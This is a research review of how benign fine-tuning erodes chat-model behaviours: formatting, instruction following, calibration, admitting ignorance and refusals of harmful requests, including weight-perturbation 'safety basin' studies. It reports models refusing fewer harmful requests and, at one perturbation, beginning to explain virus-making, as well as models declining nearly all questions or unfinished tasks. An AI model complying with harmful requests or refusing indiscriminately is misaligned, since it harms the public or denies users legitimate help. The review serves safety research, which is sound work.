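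Looking at only a few scores can easily miss large changes. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen lost 16.4% on the multilingual tests but gained 0.4% on a knowledge test and 0.7% on IFEval, so it would have seemed unharmed on the last two alone.

### Losses after legal training

The table gives the percentage change after SFT on legal data, averaged over the models in each family.

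| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −6.9 | −41.3 | −46.5 |
| Verbosity | −3.4 | −35.8 | −39.3 |
| Coverage of the key points | −0.9 | −14.1 | −18.5 |
| Attempting underspecified tasks | no major loss | −17.5 | −54.9 |
| Multi-turn consistency | no major loss | −16.6 | −10.2 |
| Instruction following | −2.1 | −13.5 | −2.9 |
| Producing a required format | −1 to −5 | −9.2 | −1 to −5 |
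| Tool use | mostly stable | −7.2 | mostly stable |
| Knowledge, maths and code | stable | −4.3 | −11.3 |

Gemma lost nearly half of its formatting but only 2.9% of its instruction following, although post-training shapes both. It also lost more of its knowledge, maths and coding than of its instruction following, although models learn those three largely in pre-training. How late a model learns a behaviour therefore does not reliably predict how much of it the model loses in fine-tuning.

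The model family matters about as much as the behaviour. Qwen changed little in most rows but did badly in the multilingual tests, where Gemma was largely unaffected. Model size had no consistent effect. Thede and colleagues can't say why the families differ, because the developers have not disclosed how they trained the original models. Qwen may already have written more like the new training answers than the other two families did.

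Llama's losses in tool use came mainly from tasks that need several tool calls in a row, while single calls held up well. Its losses in instruction following were also uneven. It followed rules about punctuation, capital letters and which language to use nearly as well as before, even though a single slip anywhere in an answer can break them. It may have done worse on length rules, since IFEval includes minimum word counts and Llama wrote about a third less after fine-tuning, but this is a guess.

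Some of the loss in multi-turn consistency may also reflect shorter answers. The researchers measured consistency by having a language model judge whether a reply to a follow-up question respected the earlier instructions and used the earlier context. Across all their runs, changes in this score correlated with changes in verbosity and formatting. A short reply has less room to use the earlier context, so a model can score lower on consistency even if it is no worse at following the conversation.

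Most other pairs of behaviours were only weakly related. The median absolute correlation was 0.21, and only 5% of the pairs were strongly correlated. Joshi and colleagues found strong correlations between most of the abilities they tracked, but the two results are compatible because the studies varied different things. Joshi and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size on a single model, so large updates damaged all the abilities together. Thede and colleagues kept the learning rate low and varied the model, the data and the training method, which affect different behaviours in different ways. At low learning rates, fine-tuning does not seem to make refusals, formatting and conversation all decline together.

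### Learning a new style

*Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) had already described a related problem, which it called format specialisation. A model fine-tuned on one task learns the format of that task's answers and then uses it on other tasks, where it doesn't belong. The paper identified this as an important cause of models losing in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt. It also found that format specialisation tends to happen at the beginning of fine-tuning.

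Their remedy, ProMoT, keeps the format out of the weights. It has two stages:

1. Freeze the model and train only a soft prompt, a short sequence of adjustable vectors placed before the input. The soft prompt absorbs the format.
2. Keep the soft prompt in place and fine-tune the model's weights on the task.

By the second stage the soft prompt already supplies the format, so the weights need to learn less of it. When the researchers trained the soft prompt and the weights together, the benefit disappeared, and a soft prompt of fixed random numbers didn't help either. The benefit depends on training the soft prompt first, which fits the finding that a model picks up the format early. The soft prompt may not absorb all of the format, however.

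The CapTrack results look like the same thing happening to chat models. SFT made answers shorter and more uniform in length, as one would expect if the models were adopting the style of their training data. Gemma also used 46.5% less formatting by default, but when a prompt required a specific structured format, its success rate fell by no more than 5%. The two tests involve different kinds of layout, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that Gemma's default changed while its ability to format on request remained largely intact.

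The training answers may well have conflicted with the models' old style. Part of the medical data consists of flashcards and exercises in classifying health advice, and neither usually needs headings.

This makes the floor for formatting hard to set. A sensible choice is the rate at which the training answers use bullets and tables. If a model used bullets in 80% of its answers before fine-tuning and 42% after, the relative loss is 48%. But if 40% of the training answers use bullets, the retained share is 0.05, because the model has taken on almost all of the new style.

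The new style was not necessarily an improvement, even within the field. For the medical models, Thede and colleagues had a language model compare each fine-tuned model's answers to patients' questions with the original model's, without labels showing which was which. The judge preferred the fine-tuned answers in only 9% to 14% of comparisons for the smaller Llama and both Gemma models, and in 30% to 42% for the rest. A change that comes from learning rather than forgetting can still be harmful, but it has a different remedy, which is to train on better-written answers.

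### Preference training

The researchers also trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each example has a prompt x, a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻. Write p for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and p₀ for the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The training minimises

L = −log σ(β · m), where m = log(p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)).

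Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant (0.1 in these runs). At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so m is zero. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the better answer over the worse one by more than the copy does.

DPO caused much less forgetting than SFT. The main runs used different data and learning rates for the two methods, so the researchers also compared them with the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. Average scores fell by 12.7% with SFT and by 2.7% with DPO.

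Thede and colleagues attribute the difference to the frozen copy, which implicitly holds the model near its starting point. The formula suggests another reason, at least for style. SFT trains the model to imitate every feature of the example answer, while DPO trains it only on the differences between the two answers. If both are plain paragraphs, the push towards plain paragraphs from y⁺ and the push away from them from y⁻ roughly cancel, so training does little to remove the model's bullet points. The updates also shrink once the model clearly favours the better answer. With β at 0.1, an example with m = 20 gets about a quarter of its original weight.

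Applying DPO after SFT restored much of what SFT had removed. Llama's loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage of key points went from 14.1% below the original to 4.8% above it. This recovery is only weak evidence that SFT had suppressed these behaviours without erasing them, because the DPO data contained 126,000 pairs, which is enough to teach a good deal from scratch. Thede and colleagues also warn that a higher score can come from padding or rigid patterns rather than real recovery.

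GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Joshi and colleagues also tested, was milder than SFT, as DPO was. Training three of the models with it on about 41,000 legal examples lowered average scores by about 4%, though Llama again lost more than that in instruction following and in producing required formats. Longer training may do more damage. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2026), Phan, Yang and colleagues found that publicly released reasoning models had got worse at core abilities such as perception, and they warn that prolonged reinforcement learning can erode basic skills when nothing keeps the model near its starting point.

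### Unsafe requests and unfinished ones

Thede and colleagues measured refusals by giving the models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. In their discussion, they report percentages on this test only for DPO on legal data, after which refusals fell by 7.1% in Llama and 1.1% in Qwen.

They also tested how models handle incomplete tasks. They took prompts of about 4,000 tokens that end with a question about a fact hidden earlier in the text, and cut off the last 100 tokens, which removed the question. After SFT, Llama attempted 17.5% fewer of these tasks and Gemma 54.9% fewer, with both declining more often.

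Fine-tuning makes models more willing to help with a crime but less willing to help with an innocent, unfinished request. The two sets of figures come from different training methods, which partly explains the contrast. The two kinds of refusal may also be different behaviours. To decline a harmful request, a model has to recognise harm and act on it, and Cao and colleagues found that harmless training can weaken the link between the two. Declining an unfinished request depends on noticing that there is nothing to answer. Legal and medical data often pairs a document with a question about it, and a model trained on such pairs may become quicker to respond that the document doesn't settle the matter. This explanation is speculative, but it doesn't require a general change in willingness to help.

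The scoring could also exaggerate the contrast. Thede and colleagues describe the right response as recognising that the task is incomplete, rather than refusing or inventing an answer, but they define the score as how often the model attempts the task rather than refusing. If Gemma had begun to reply that the text contained no question, that would fit their description of the right response, but the judge might record it as a refusal. Some of the 54.9% could therefore be an improvement.

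A single refusal rate that pooled harmful and unfinished requests would hide all of this, because a model could become both less safe and less helpful without the rate changing.

### Does formatting erode faster than safety?

The 41% and 47% losses in formatting followed SFT, while the 7.1% loss in refusals followed DPO, so comparing them can't show that formatting is far more fragile than safety. After DPO, verbosity fell by at most 6.7% in any family, slightly less than Llama's refusals did. At least for Llama, then, there is no large gap between style and safety when both are measured after DPO.

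The percentages are also hard to compare because relative change depends on the starting rate. Suppose Llama originally refused 90% of the harmful requests. A relative loss of 7.1% takes it to 83.6%, while the share it complies with rises from 10% to 16.4%, a relative increase of 64%. Both figures describe the same 13 prompts out of 200, counted either as lost refusals or as added compliance. Formatting losses can look large because some elements are rare to begin with. In a hypothetical model, bullets might fall from 80% of answers to 64%, tables from 10% to 7% and emojis from 20% to 2%. The average relative loss is 47%, almost the same as Gemma's, though most of the bullets remain. Emojis did show the steepest and most consistent decline in the real runs. Thede and colleagues note that relative change makes models with high starting scores look more stable, and the same applies to behaviours.

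Some refusal may also predate post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, a set of base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models refused 90%, so post-training had added only 42 points. If a fall from 90% to 83.6% comes entirely out of those 42 points, the model has lost 15% of what post-training added, about twice the loss as a share of the full 90%. The base rate isn't a floor, since some of the models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned refused far less than 48% of requests, but it is a reasonable reference point for measuring how quickly post-training wears off.

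The decimals also make these figures look more certain than they are. If Qwen started near 90% as well, its loss of 1.1% amounts to about two prompts in 200 for each model. When the researchers repeated the scoring with different judges, the measured changes typically varied by 1.1 percentage points. They also fixed the random seed, so their runs don't show how much the results would vary with a different one. In the runs by Fraser and colleagues, the seed affected the results considerably.

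Tool use is a better comparison than formatting because, like refusal, it is a product of post-training and has right and wrong answers. Judging by the researchers' description, neither the legal data nor the general data appears to contain tool calls or refusals. After DPO on legal data, Qwen lost 5.3% of its tool use and 1.1% of its refusals, while Llama lost less than 5% of its tool use and 7.1% of its refusals. Refusal therefore held up better than tool use in Qwen but worse in Llama. The gaps are small and the noise is considerable, so neither result would be surprising if the two behaviours were equally fragile.

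The SFT results support the narrower claim that a low learning rate does not stop a model from taking on a new style, whatever its effect on refusals. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, equal to the lowest that Lin and colleagues tried, responses from Llama and Gemma became more than a third shorter and lost over 40% of their usual formatting. The experiments can't show how early the change came, because the researchers tested the models only before and after training.

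### General data in place of legal data

Thede and colleagues tested whether models lose general behaviours because the fine-tuning data is specialised. They replaced the legal data with equally large samples from Tulu 3, a public collection of general instructions and preferences, and changed nothing else. They ran this test on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the smaller Llama and the larger Gemma.

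General data was not reliably better. Averaged over models and training methods, it had these effects compared with legal data:

| Less forgetting with Tulu 3 | More forgetting with Tulu 3 |
|---|---|
| Coping with rephrased questions | Maths and reasoning (slightly) |
| Coverage of key points | Refusing unsafe requests |
| Producing a required format | Instruction following (modestly) |
| | Avoiding unsupported additions |

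The result for unsafe requests fits what Cao and colleagues found about open-ended instructions. It is still a little surprising, because the full Tulu 3 collection includes examples of refusals, although a sample may contain few of them. The two kinds of data also differ less than they seem to, since half of the legal SFT mixture was already general data.

They next removed the general half of the legal mixture to see whether it had been protecting the models. Adding general data had reduced forgetting in some behaviours and increased it in others, particularly in the WILL and HOW groups. This may be because the general data came from public collections written by other people and models, so it gave Llama practice at answering ordinary questions but in a style that was not its own. Using such data therefore differs from replaying a model's own earlier data or its own text, which Marek and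 colleagues study.

Limiting how far the weights moved didn't selectively protect the vulnerable behaviours either. Using LoRA, or averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, reduced forgetting but also reduced the gain on legal tasks. Raising the LoRA learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ improved legal performance but increased forgetting. Thede and colleagues conclude that adjusting such settings does little to avoid the trade-off. Joshi and colleagues were more optimistic, since some of their gentler settings improved both learning and retention. But they also adjusted the batch size, whereas Thede and colleagues kept other training settings fixed when varying the learning rate.

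A later and much larger project at Thomson Reuters shows that instruction following and safety can move in opposite directions. *Thomson* (2026), by Chen, Parker and colleagues, reports that the company continued training Qwen3.5-397B for law, tax and journalism, while taking care to preserve its other abilities. The model's instruction-following score rose from 85.6 to 91.4, but its adversarial safety score fell from 95.9 to 93.4, and a separate robustness score within the safety group fell from 66.7 to 60.3. The team had also retrained the model's values, and its political neutrality score rose from 51.5 to 97.3, so the small safety losses can't be attributed to harmless data alone. The losses did not recur in the 35-billion-parameter version, where the adversarial score barely changed (89.2 to 89.1) and the robustness score rose from 48.7 to 56.3.

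## Calibration and admitting ignorance after fine-tuning

Calibration is awkward to compare with refusals because post-training usually makes it worse. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured expected calibration error in base models and in the chat models that developers made from them. These are some of their results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam:

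| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Post-training hardly changed accuracy but made the models far too confident. The Gemma-3-27B chat model got 47.8% of its answers right with a calibration error of 0.48, so its average confidence must have been around 96% if it was overconfident throughout. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, post-training raised the Gemma models' mean confidence from about 40% to over 90%.

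If benign fine-tuning only undid the effects of post-training, a model would become better calibrated as it lost its refusals. Hu and colleagues produced a similar effect without any training by blending a chat model's weights with those of its base model. For Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, a blend 70% of the way from base to chat had a calibration error of 0.065, against 0.320 for the chat model, and answered slightly more questions correctly. But toxicity rose as the blends moved towards the base model.

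### Token probabilities, stated confidence and "I don't know"

A model can express confidence or doubt through the probability it gives to its answer, through a stated figure ("I am 80% sure"), or through behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) warns against treating these as interchangeable.

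Good calibration of token probabilities comes from pre-training, because the pre-training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token really comes next. Only stated confidence and admissions of ignorance plausibly come from post-training, so only they can be fairly compared with refusals.

Post-training may change how a model talks about its confidence, but it doesn't seem to teach the model to state that confidence accurately. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six base models and their chat versions for a percentage confidence in each option of multiple-choice questions, including the wrong options. The chat version was worse calibrated in all six pairs. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, the calibration error rose from 0.17 to 0.41.

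The chat model's stated confidence was also 18 points higher on average when the researchers presented an answer as the model's own than when they presented the same answer as the user's. A measured change in calibration after fine-tuning could therefore partly reflect a change in how the model treats its own turn in a conversation.

Outsiders usually have to measure a model's starting calibration themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families.

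### The Brier score

A model can't get a perfect Brier score just by reporting its average accuracy every time, as it can with expected calibration error. For N answers the score is

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²,

where p_i is the model's confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The expected score is lowest when each confidence matches the real chance of being right.

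Take the earlier example of 100 answers, in which the model is 90% confident in 60 answers and gets 45 of them right, and is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 right. The calibration error was 0.09. For the Brier score, a right answer at 90% confidence contributes 0.1² = 0.01 and a wrong one 0.9² = 0.81. At 60% confidence the contributions are 0.16 and 0.36. The score is

(45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.222.

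If the model had correctly reported 75% instead of 90% for the first group, the score would have been 0.2085. So miscalibration accounts for only 0.0135 of the total, and the rest arises because the model can't tell which of its answers are right. A model's Brier score can therefore get worse because the model knows less, even if it reports confidence the same way as before. Each answer that goes from right to wrong while the model stays 90% confident adds 0.8 to the sum of squared errors.

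### Stated confidence after training on new facts

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a model's stated confidence and instruction following after the same fine-tuning. They trained the chat version of Qwen3-4B on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so nearly all the facts were new to it. They then gave it multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and asked for a letter and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

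They compared standard SFT with a schedule that sets the learning rate to a constant divided by √L, up to a fixed maximum, where L is a running average of the training loss over recent batches. The model therefore takes smaller steps when the data is unfamiliar and larger ones as it learns. They justify this schedule with a mathematical bound on forgetting. They also trained the model on chemistry questions and on instructions in Galician, a language spoken in north-western Spain.

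The table shows changes in points from the original model, with the Brier score multiplied by 100.

| Training data | Schedule | Brier score (a rise is worse) | TruthfulQA accuracy | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New facts | Standard | +14.7 | −13.9 | −9.4 |
| New facts | Loss-adaptive | +9.1 | −2.6 | +0.5 |
| Chemistry | Standard | +1.4 | −5.9 | −17.6 |
| Chemistry | Loss-adaptive | +2.6 | +0.2 | −4.4 |
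| Galician | Standard | +6.2 | −7.8 | −25.1 |
| Galician | Loss-adaptive | +3.3 | −4.0 | 0.0 |

On new facts, the loss-adaptive schedule learned the task about as well as standard SFT (83.3% against 83.5%) and preserved instruction following, but the Brier score still rose by 9.1 points. In this case, calibration was harder to protect than instruction following.

Lost accuracy probably explains most of the rise in Brier score under standard SFT. If the model had stayed 90% confident in everything while its accuracy fell by 13.9 points, its Brier score would have risen by 0.8 × 13.9, or about 11 of the 14.7 points. Under the loss-adaptive schedule, the same calculation gives only 2 of the 9.1 points, so most of that rise must come from changes in the model's stated confidence. This split is rough, because the accuracy figures come from a separate run of TruthfulQA that didn't ask for a confidence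 score. But it suggests that the schedule preserved the model's accuracy better than its calibration.

Results on the other two datasets show that calibration and instruction following don't always erode in the same order. Chemistry training lowered the model's IFEval score by 17.6 points but barely changed its Brier score. Shorter answers may explain some of the IFEval losses. After standard SFT on new facts, the model's average IFEval answer shrank from 1,721 characters to 572, and Prashant and colleagues suggest that shorter answers satisfy fewer of the constraints. This wouldn't affect the calibration results, because those answers are only a letter and a number.

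Prashant and colleagues did not test whether the models still refused harmful requests, so these runs can't place refusals in the order.

### Overconfidence from familiar material

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found that training on facts a model already knows damages the calibration of its token probabilities more than training on new facts does, contrary to what the invented authors might suggest. They sorted questions from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, by whether the chat version of Llama-3-8B could already answer them. They then built six training sets of equal size, ranging from entirely unknown to entirely known, and fine-tuned the model on each.

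The model's calibration got worse as the training set included more known material, and replacing even a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones did some harm. The same pattern appeared on other tests and in other models. On known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas on unknown questions the two rose together. At step 600, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 85% of the time with training on unknown questions, and 77% of the time with training on known ones.

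The training loss explains this fairly well. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.9 already answers correctly, but raising that probability to 0.99 still cuts its loss from 0.105 to 0.010. The model has little else to learn from familiar questions, so it becomes more confident, and the extra confidence carries over to questions it gets wrong. When Wang and colleagues penalised high confidence only on known examples, calibration error on OpenBookQA fell from 11.2% to 2.5% without reducing accuracy.

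This complicates the idea that practice preserves a behaviour. Training on familiar questions gives the model practice at answering correctly, but it also worsens the model's calibration. The result doesn't contradict the experiment with invented authors, because one concerns token probabilities and the other stated confidence.

Fine-tuning can also improve calibration. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) took four chat models that preference training had left badly calibrated and fine-tuned them with LoRA on 3,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions. The models' calibration error fell from 14–20% to 2–7%, and it also fell on a science test not used in the training. Xiao and colleagues believe that preference training had taught the models to settle on one option whether or not it was right, and that training on correct answers reduced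 their confidence in wrong ones.

Both studies used questions from OpenBookQA, and their results are compatible because they made different comparisons. Wang and colleagues compared models trained on different mixtures of data, while Xiao and colleagues compared each model with its own poorly calibrated starting point. A model can be better calibrated after fine-tuning than before and still be more overconfident than it would have been if trained on less familiar data.

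Token-probability calibration is nearly useless as a comparison for judging which behaviour erodes first. Fine-tuning can improve or worsen it, depending on the starting model and how much of the data the model already knows, whereas harmless instruction data nearly always weakens refusals to some extent.

### Declining to answer unknown questions

Admitting ignorance is the trained behaviour most similar to a safety refusal. Developers train chat models to decline some questions they cannot answer, so in both cases the model has to refuse a user who wants an answer. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuning on question-answering data affects this behaviour, which they call honesty.

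They fine-tuned several chat models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, on datasets such as HotpotQA (factual questions that need several pieces of information) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions). They then tested the models on five sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones contain a false premise or ask about a concept that does not exist.

Shi and colleagues used two scores. F1 combines recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, with precision, the share of its refusals that fall on unanswerable questions:

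F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The other score, called refusal Δ, is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the refusal rate on answerable ones. It is more reliable than F1, which rewards indiscriminate refusal. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines everything gets an F1 of 66.7 (precision 0.5, recall 1) but a refusal Δ of zero.

When the researchers mixed examples of "I don't know" into the HotpotQA training, F1 was between 66.9 and 67.1 on three of the five tests, but the refusal gap was only 1 to 7 points. The model had apparently learned to decline almost everything on those tests.

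It is hard to quantify how much honesty fine-tuning removed. Shi and colleagues plot a substantial decline during HotpotQA training, but their score tables omit the original model. They also report that their repair method recovers 33.25% of the lost honesty, which can't be literally true of the F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B. After HotpotQA training, the repair raised the average F1 by 20.9 points, from 52.0 to 72.8. If that were a third of the loss, the original model would have scored about 115, above the maximum of 100. The repaired scores are 40% higher than the fine-tuned ones for HotpotQA and 28% higher for MedMCQA, so 33.25% is probably an average gain relative to the fine-tuned model.

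### Did the model still recognise its ignorance?

Shi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning left the model's knowledge of its limits intact and damaged only its ability to express that knowledge. Their best evidence comes from linear probes trained on the original model's hidden states to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The probes still separated them well when applied to the fine-tuned model without retraining. Cao and colleagues' harmfulness probes similarly kept working in models that had stopped refusing.

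It is less clear what the probes detect. The questions came from FalseQA, which tests false premises, and a question with an absurd premise looks odd whatever the model knows. A probe could detect that oddness rather than the model's awareness of its own ignorance. A stricter test would use ordinary questions that one model can answer and another can't.

The fine-tuned model also recovered much of its honesty quickly, after 60 steps of training on examples that included "I don't know". This fits the idea that fine-tuning had suppressed the habit of admitting ignorance, but 60 steps might also be enough to teach the habit to a model that never had it, and the experiment did not include such a model as a control. Putting a few examples of suitable uncertainty in the prompt did not work, and after HotpotQA training it lowered F1 on all five tests. That is a little surprising if the habit was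 only suppressed.

The repair method works on the weights directly:

1. Use 128 honesty examples and 128 task examples to estimate how much each neuron matters for honesty and for the new task. Here a neuron is one row of a weight matrix, and its importance is the average squared gradient.
2. In each layer, pick the half of the neurons that matter most for honesty relative to the task.
3. Keep only the 40% of layers in which fine-tuning moved those neurons furthest.
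4. Return the chosen neurons to their values before fine-tuning.
5. Adjust them slightly to compensate for the neurons that keep their new values, so that the layer's outputs on the honesty examples stay close to the original model's.

The method changes 20% of the parameters (0.5 × 0.4), and accuracy on the new task stays within half a point of where it was. Shi and colleagues also tried choosing neurons at random and leaving out the compensation. The table gives averages over the five honesty tests for Llama-3.1-8B.

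| Repair | HotpotQA: F1 | HotpotQA: refusal gap | MedMCQA: F1 | MedMCQA: refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 31.1 | 57.2 | 34.6 |
| Random neurons | 54.2 | 23.0 | 58.7 | 35.1 |
| Chosen neurons | 66.0 | 33.1 | 65.7 | 41.8 |
| Random neurons, compensated | 65.4 | 36.3 | 67.4 | 40.4 |
| Chosen neurons, compensated | 72.8 | 42.6 | 73.0 | 46.2 |

Choosing the right neurons clearly helps. But in the HotpotQA model, restoring them without compensation widened the refusal gap by only 2 points, so most of the 14-point gain in F1 came from declining more questions of both kinds. On FalseQA, even the full method narrowed the gap from 23.3 to 17.6 points while raising F1 from 56.5 to 68.3.

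In a model of this size, 20% of the parameters is about 1.6 billion, many times more than a typical LoRA run trains. And because the method copies old values back from the original model, it would work just as well on a behaviour that fine-tuning had erased. The successful repair shows roughly where the damage was, but it can't show that the fine-tuned model still contained what it needed to be honest. That claim depends on the probes.

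### How close is the parallel with safety?

Fine-tuning weakens a model's habit of admitting ignorance in a similar way to its habit of refusing. In both cases, the model learns to decline in post-training, harmless data without refusals weakens the habit, and a probe can still detect the distinction the habit depended on. If the same thing happens to a behaviour unrelated to dangerous requests, the pattern isn't specific to safety. Harmless fine-tuning may weaken any learned tendency to hold back when the user wants an answer.

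These results don't establish that safety and admitting ignorance erode at the same speed, because Shi and colleagues did not test their models on harmful requests and Cao and colleagues did not test theirs on unanswerable questions. The closest comparison comes from the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which both teams trained on medical exam questions. Harmful compliance barely rose after Cao and colleagues trained it on MedQA, while Shi and colleagues treat the model they trained on MedMCQA as needing its honesty repaired. This suggests that admitting ignorance is more fragile than safety. However, the datasets and training settings differ, and without an honesty score from before fine-tuning, the size of the difference is unknown.

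If the difference is real, it could depend on how closely the training data resembles the test, which might also explain the small effect of maths training on refusals. A question about a nonexistent concept looks much like an exam question, and a model that has just been trained on thousands of exam questions has practised answering that sort of prompt.

The content of the training answers also matters. In Shi and colleagues' HotpotQA training, every question had an answer, whereas Thede and colleagues' legal data made Llama and Gemma models more likely to decline unfinished requests. Two forms of declining for lack of information can therefore move in opposite directions, depending on the responses in the new data.

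## How far the weights can move before safety, coding or mathematics fails

Which behaviour a model loses first depends heavily on its fine-tuning data. To remove the effect of the data, researchers can add random changes to the weights, without any training, and test what still works at each distance from the original weights. Kim and colleagues did this with Llama-2-Chat. If refusals have a smaller basin than other abilities, meaning that they survive only smaller changes, they may be fragile whatever the model trains on. Two larger studies disagree about whether safety behaves differently from other abilities.

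### Two measurements with random directions

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, examined four chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B.

1. They drew a random number from a bell curve for every weight. Together these numbers form a direction d.
2. They rescaled the direction layer by layer, using d̂_i = (d_i / ‖d_i‖) · ‖θ_i‖. Here θ_i is the weights in layer i, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. In each layer, the direction is then as large as the weights themselves.
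3. They added α times this direction to the weights, for a series of values of α between −0.5 and 0.5. At α = 0.1, every layer has moved by 10% of its own size.
4. At each value they gave the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench and counted the answers without a refusal phrase.

Near the original weights, all four models kept refusing. Beyond a certain distance, refusals collapsed almost at once, so a graph of harmful answers against distance looks like a basin with steep walls. The same shape appeared with a different set of harmful prompts and with a language model as judge. For comparison, Peng and colleagues moved Llama-2's weights in a random direction and tested it on three subjects from the MMLU exam: abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy. Its scores changed gradually, and the researchers concluded that the basin shape is "unique to the safety of LLM".

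Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, looked for basins in several abilities. They used chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. They too changed the weights by random amounts drawn from a bell curve, but they did not rescale these amounts by layer, so α is the typical change to each weight. The total distance is α√n, where n is the number of weights. In Qwen, an α of 0.003 gives a distance of about 251. A layer with small weights moves proportionally further with this method than with the other study's, so the two studies' distances are not comparable.

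At each distance, the model wrote answers to AdvBench (safety), MMLU (basic language ability), GSM8K (maths) and HumanEval (programming), and each answer counted as a success or a failure. To put the four scores on one scale, Chen and colleagues calculated

loss = 1 − (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min),

where S is the score at a given distance, and S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest scores along the line. This is close to one minus the retained share, with the score of a wrecked model as the floor.

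All four abilities had basins, but how the safety basin's width ranked against the others depended on the model. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as wide as the one for basic language ability, and the coding basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower. Chen and colleagues infer that benign fine-tuning is most likely to make Llama and Qwen lose coding ability, while Mistral may be more prone to losing safety.

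The coding scores for Qwen show what the edge of a basin looks like:

| Typical change per weight | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

At 0.003 the model keeps 91% of its original score, and at 0.006 it keeps none of it. The absolute widths are less certain than they appear in the table, because the paper gives the noise level behind its safety guarantee for Qwen as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. This discrepancy doesn't affect comparisons between abilities on the same graph.

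### Why the two studies disagree

Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to grading. They say the earlier knowledge scores used the probabilities a model gives to possible answers, whereas their own used the answers it writes. When they scored Qwen by probabilities, its curve became smooth too. A model that always writes the most likely token doesn't change its answer until another token becomes more likely. If noise cuts the probability of opening with "I cannot" from 99% to 60%, the model still refuses every time.

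This is probably not the whole explanation. A multiple-choice test usually counts the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so each question has a threshold too. The spread of the thresholds may matter more. Suppose 80 refusals each fail somewhere between 9 and 11 units of noise, while 80 correct exam answers fail anywhere from 0 to 11. As noise increases, the refusal rate stays level until 9 and then drops sharply, while the exam score falls gradually from the start. Llama-2 refuses nearly all AdvBench requests, mostly with the same stock openings, whereas its exam answers range from confident to barely better than a guess.

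If this is right, the cliff is little evidence of fragility. In the example, the refusals last longer than most of the correct exam answers. Even a real difference between safety and MMLU would be hard to interpret, because MMLU mostly tests knowledge from pre-training. Coding and maths are somewhat better comparisons, since post-training improves both, but neither study tested formatting or instruction following.

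Chen and colleagues also observe that easier tests tend to have wider basins. Refusing is easy in the sense that the model needs only the right opening and can then phrase the rest in many ways, whereas one wrong line can break a program. Copies of a Qwen model with added noise all refused a request for help with hacking, though their wording differed.

Sample answers printed by Peng and colleagues show that moving the weights in a single direction isn't enough to tell whether safety or mathematics fails first. They asked Llama-2 for a tutorial on computer viruses and for the total spending of a company that invests $8,000 one year and half as much the next. At α = −0.25, the model correctly answered $12,000 but began to explain how to make a virus. Moving the same distance the opposite way, to α = +0.25, reversed the order of failure. The model refused to help with the virus but complained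 that the spending question was unclear. At −0.5 and +0.5 it wrote gibberish, which the keyword test counts as lost safety.

A safety basin depends on the system prompt as well as the weights. Peng and colleagues measured the share of requests that did not draw a harmful answer, averaged over the whole range of α. For an earlier version of Mistral-7B, removing the default system prompt lowered this average from 74% to 21%.

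### Fine-tuning does not move at random

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a random direction misses almost all of the path a model takes in fine-tuning. To see fine-tuning leave the basin, they instead used the straight line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, but only for training that included deliberately harmful data.

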